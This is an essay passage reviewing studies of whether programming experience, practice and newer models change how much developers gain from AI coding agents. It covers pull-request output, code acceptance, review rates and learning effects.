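Before coding agents, AI seemed to help beginners most. MIT Sloan describes field experiments with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as a person typed. Recent hires and junior developers increased their output by 27 to 39 per cent, compared with 8 to 13 per cent for senior developers.

These percentages measure how much people gained over their own earlier output, so they don't show who did better work. Suppose a junior developer goes from 10 finished tasks a month to 13, and a senior one from 20 to 22. The junior has gained more from the tool, but the senior is still far ahead. Most studies measure this kind of gain, while Steinberger's comparison is about who plays well.

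Less experienced workers were more likely to accept autocomplete's suggestions, but agents may have reversed that pattern. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, of companies that use Cursor. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6 per cent more often, even after Sarkar accounted for their role, seniority and industry. Companies also merged 39 per cent more code per week after the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, compared with companies that didn't have it.

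Perhaps experienced developers write clearer requests and so get better code. They were also more likely to begin by asking the agent for a plan or an explanation, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. But the acceptance rate is an awkward measure of skill, because a vibe coder who always presses "Accept All", as Karpathy describes, would have a perfect score.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) examined how experienced developers supervise agents. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 professionals work for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of experience. Nine of the 13 were working in areas they knew well and carefully reviewed every change. One gave the agent a long, detailed prompt but told it to "do just step 1". Survey respondents said they had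 to modify the agent's code about half the time.

Three of the professionals worked more like Steinberger. They were doing unfamiliar work, let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code, but they still used their general knowledge of software. Two stopped the agent from installing third-party code they didn't want, and one used a debugger to find out why the program wasn't working properly. The one building a login system reviewed the agent's plan first to make sure each piece could be tested.

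A beginner would struggle to do any of this, so the study makes it plausible that programming skill helps. It doesn't show how much it helps, because the researchers observed no beginners and didn't measure whether closer supervision led to better software. They also recruited survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, where people who like agents are easy to find.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison by seniority. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and didn't limit anyone's use. The table shows how much each group's monthly pull requests rose after its members started using AI.

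| Group | Developers | Estimated rise in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers without a senior title | 163 | 27% |
| Senior engineers | 110 | 42% |
| Staff engineers | 55 | 39% |
| Principal engineers | 16 | 38% |
| Managers | 42 | 86% |

The senior groups seem to have gained more than ordinary engineers, but the differences among the four engineering groups were small enough to be due to chance. Managers gained the most, which Steinberger might take as support for his view that running a team prepares people to run agents. He et al. suggest instead that AI let managers who had shipped little code contribute more. When someone's output starts low, a small increase can nearly double it.

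Everyone in these comparisons was a working programmer. A gap between junior and senior engineers is weak evidence about someone like Kevin Roose, who built his lunch-packing app without being able to write code.

### Whether practice helps

The company study also provides the best evidence on practice. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then compared that change with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. This removes the effect of anything that helped everyone at once, including a new model.

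By this measure, developers produced about 12 per cent more pull requests when they first started using AI. By April 2026 the estimated gain had reached 46 per cent. Most of that increase was associated with how much AI-written code a developer had accumulated, as Steinberger would predict.

But the gain depended much more on how heavily people used AI than on how long they had been using it. The average gain was 32 per cent after three months, 27 per cent after six and 41 per cent after nine, so it did not rise steadily. Light users gained nothing, while the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output within a month of starting. Practice probably explains little of such a quick gain.

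High output may also lead to heavy use. A developer who ships a lot of code with an agent accumulates many AI-written lines, whether or not they have learned anything about prompting. For this reason, the researchers treat the link between accumulated use and output as an association.

Practice with an agent could even hold back a person's programming skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn something new with or without AI. Those who used AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it. The lowest scores came from developers who had delegated the work to the AI.

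The experiment involved a single learning task, so it can't show what happens to someone who works with agents for a year. It also tested people without AI, which they may never need to work without. But the knowledge they failed to pick up would help them notice an agent's mistakes. Practicing either scales or songs makes someone a better guitarist, but a novice who hands everything to an agent may get better at prompting and learn very little about programming.

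*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) raises a similar concern about students, whose abilities may disappear without the tool.

### More code and more software

The company in the study by He and colleagues reached its target ten months after setting it. The average developer's pull requests rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The share that developers later undid didn't rise. The new pull requests were larger, so the increase didn't come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

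Reverts are a crude measure of quality, though. They include changes that break something soon enough for a colleague to remove them, but miss a slow leak of customer data or code that will be hard to modify next year. People were also checking changes less closely. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84 per cent of pull requests. The figures don't show the flood of "vibe slop" that Zechner and Ronacher warn about, but they don't rule out a slower decline in quality.

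The study doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because nobody measured how well the developers programmed or prompted. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The gains were also much larger in newer projects, at 44 per cent, than in older ones, where the estimated 12 per cent gain could be due to chance. A developer with a new project might therefore look more skilled with AI than an equally good colleague maintaining old code.

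Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They combined public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, before AI use was so common. Autocomplete increased commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. Releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30 per cent.

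The contrast is a little less stark than it looks. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents can't publish releases themselves. But the drop is still large for agents that work alongside a programmer, which increased lines of code by 741 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity is zero for things that are only useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and rises as they become interchangeable. At 0.25, even a huge supply of code adds little without more human work.

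Some of that human work probably takes programming skill, since a person has to decide whether a change is safe to publish, and some of it is just waiting for approvals. The researchers did not compare skilled and unskilled people at this stage, so they can't say whether experts get more of their code released. They did find that less active developers gained more from AI, but less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled, since a senior engineer may spend most of the week reviewing other people's work.

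They also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may not have found the good ones yet. The totals don't distinguish experts' apps from beginners' apps.

### Whether better models make the skill obsolete

Willison has argued both that using agents well takes great skill and that they need much less supervision than they used to. On Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in April, he recalled that agents' code mostly worked but needed very close attention before GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. After that, he said, "almost all of the time it does what you told it to do". Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, also calls it a great misconception that the tools are easy to use well, and says that using them well takes "every inch of my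 25 years of experience".

Throughout his career, Steinberger had been unusually quick at building prototypes. He said this used to be his selling point, but now "Anyone can do what I could do". His sense of how long software takes to build had also become unreliable, because an agent might take 20 minutes to do a job he would have estimated at two weeks. He relies on a similar sense to judge when an agent has been working for too long, so he presumably has to keep relearning it.

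When Willison returned to the podcast in November 2026, he was asked whether the world would still need experienced engineers. He listed things they know, such as what is worth building, which compromises to accept and how to make software fast and secure, and said that only the ability to type out code was fading. On *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026), he calls his engineering skills "the reason I can operate these things so fast", and says he struggles to imagine a non-specialist making software that is also good for other people to use.

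This is testimony from one very experienced engineer, who can't know how fast he would be without his experience. The conclusion also flatters engineers. METR (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such impressions. In its survey of AI users that spring, respondents estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work, but METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects that its staff remembered the earlier trial, in which programmers wrongly thought they were faster with AI.

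Still, Willison is more specific than Steinberger about which skill matters. He credits engineering knowledge, which would be useful with any model, rather than skill at wording prompts. His exception for personal software also matters. In the show notes for *Coding is solved*, Rachitsky (2026) promises a one-line prompt for vibe coding a first game. If one line is enough, a beginner who wants a game to play at home needs little prompting skill and may need no programming skill.

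Better models could make prompting skill obsolete much sooner than programming skill. Steinberger's instructions to models to take more time or use the latest version of Tailwind stopped being useful within months. Knowing that a shop may have to keep old invoices when a customer deletes an account will stay useful until agents reliably ask about it.

The large studies can't yet show how quickly this is happening. A study by He and colleagues tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after three new Claude models came out, and found no clear change. But almost everyone at the company used AI by then, and only 36 non-users remained for comparison after the last release. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from AI did follow the timing of major model launches. Neither study tested whether the gap between experts and beginners narrowed after a launch.

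Better models also change what people attempt. Cursor and Sarkar studied developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the release of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi for Cursor, reports that developers responded to better models by using AI more and taking on harder work. Cursor profits when developers use AI more, but the finding is plausible. A task that took skill last year may be easy now, and the person who struggled with it may have moved on to something harder.

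Using AI for work beyond their skills can leave developers unable to check the result. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37 per cent described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the developer has to judge it. A developer who has just used an agent to write their first database code, for example, has little experience to judge it with.
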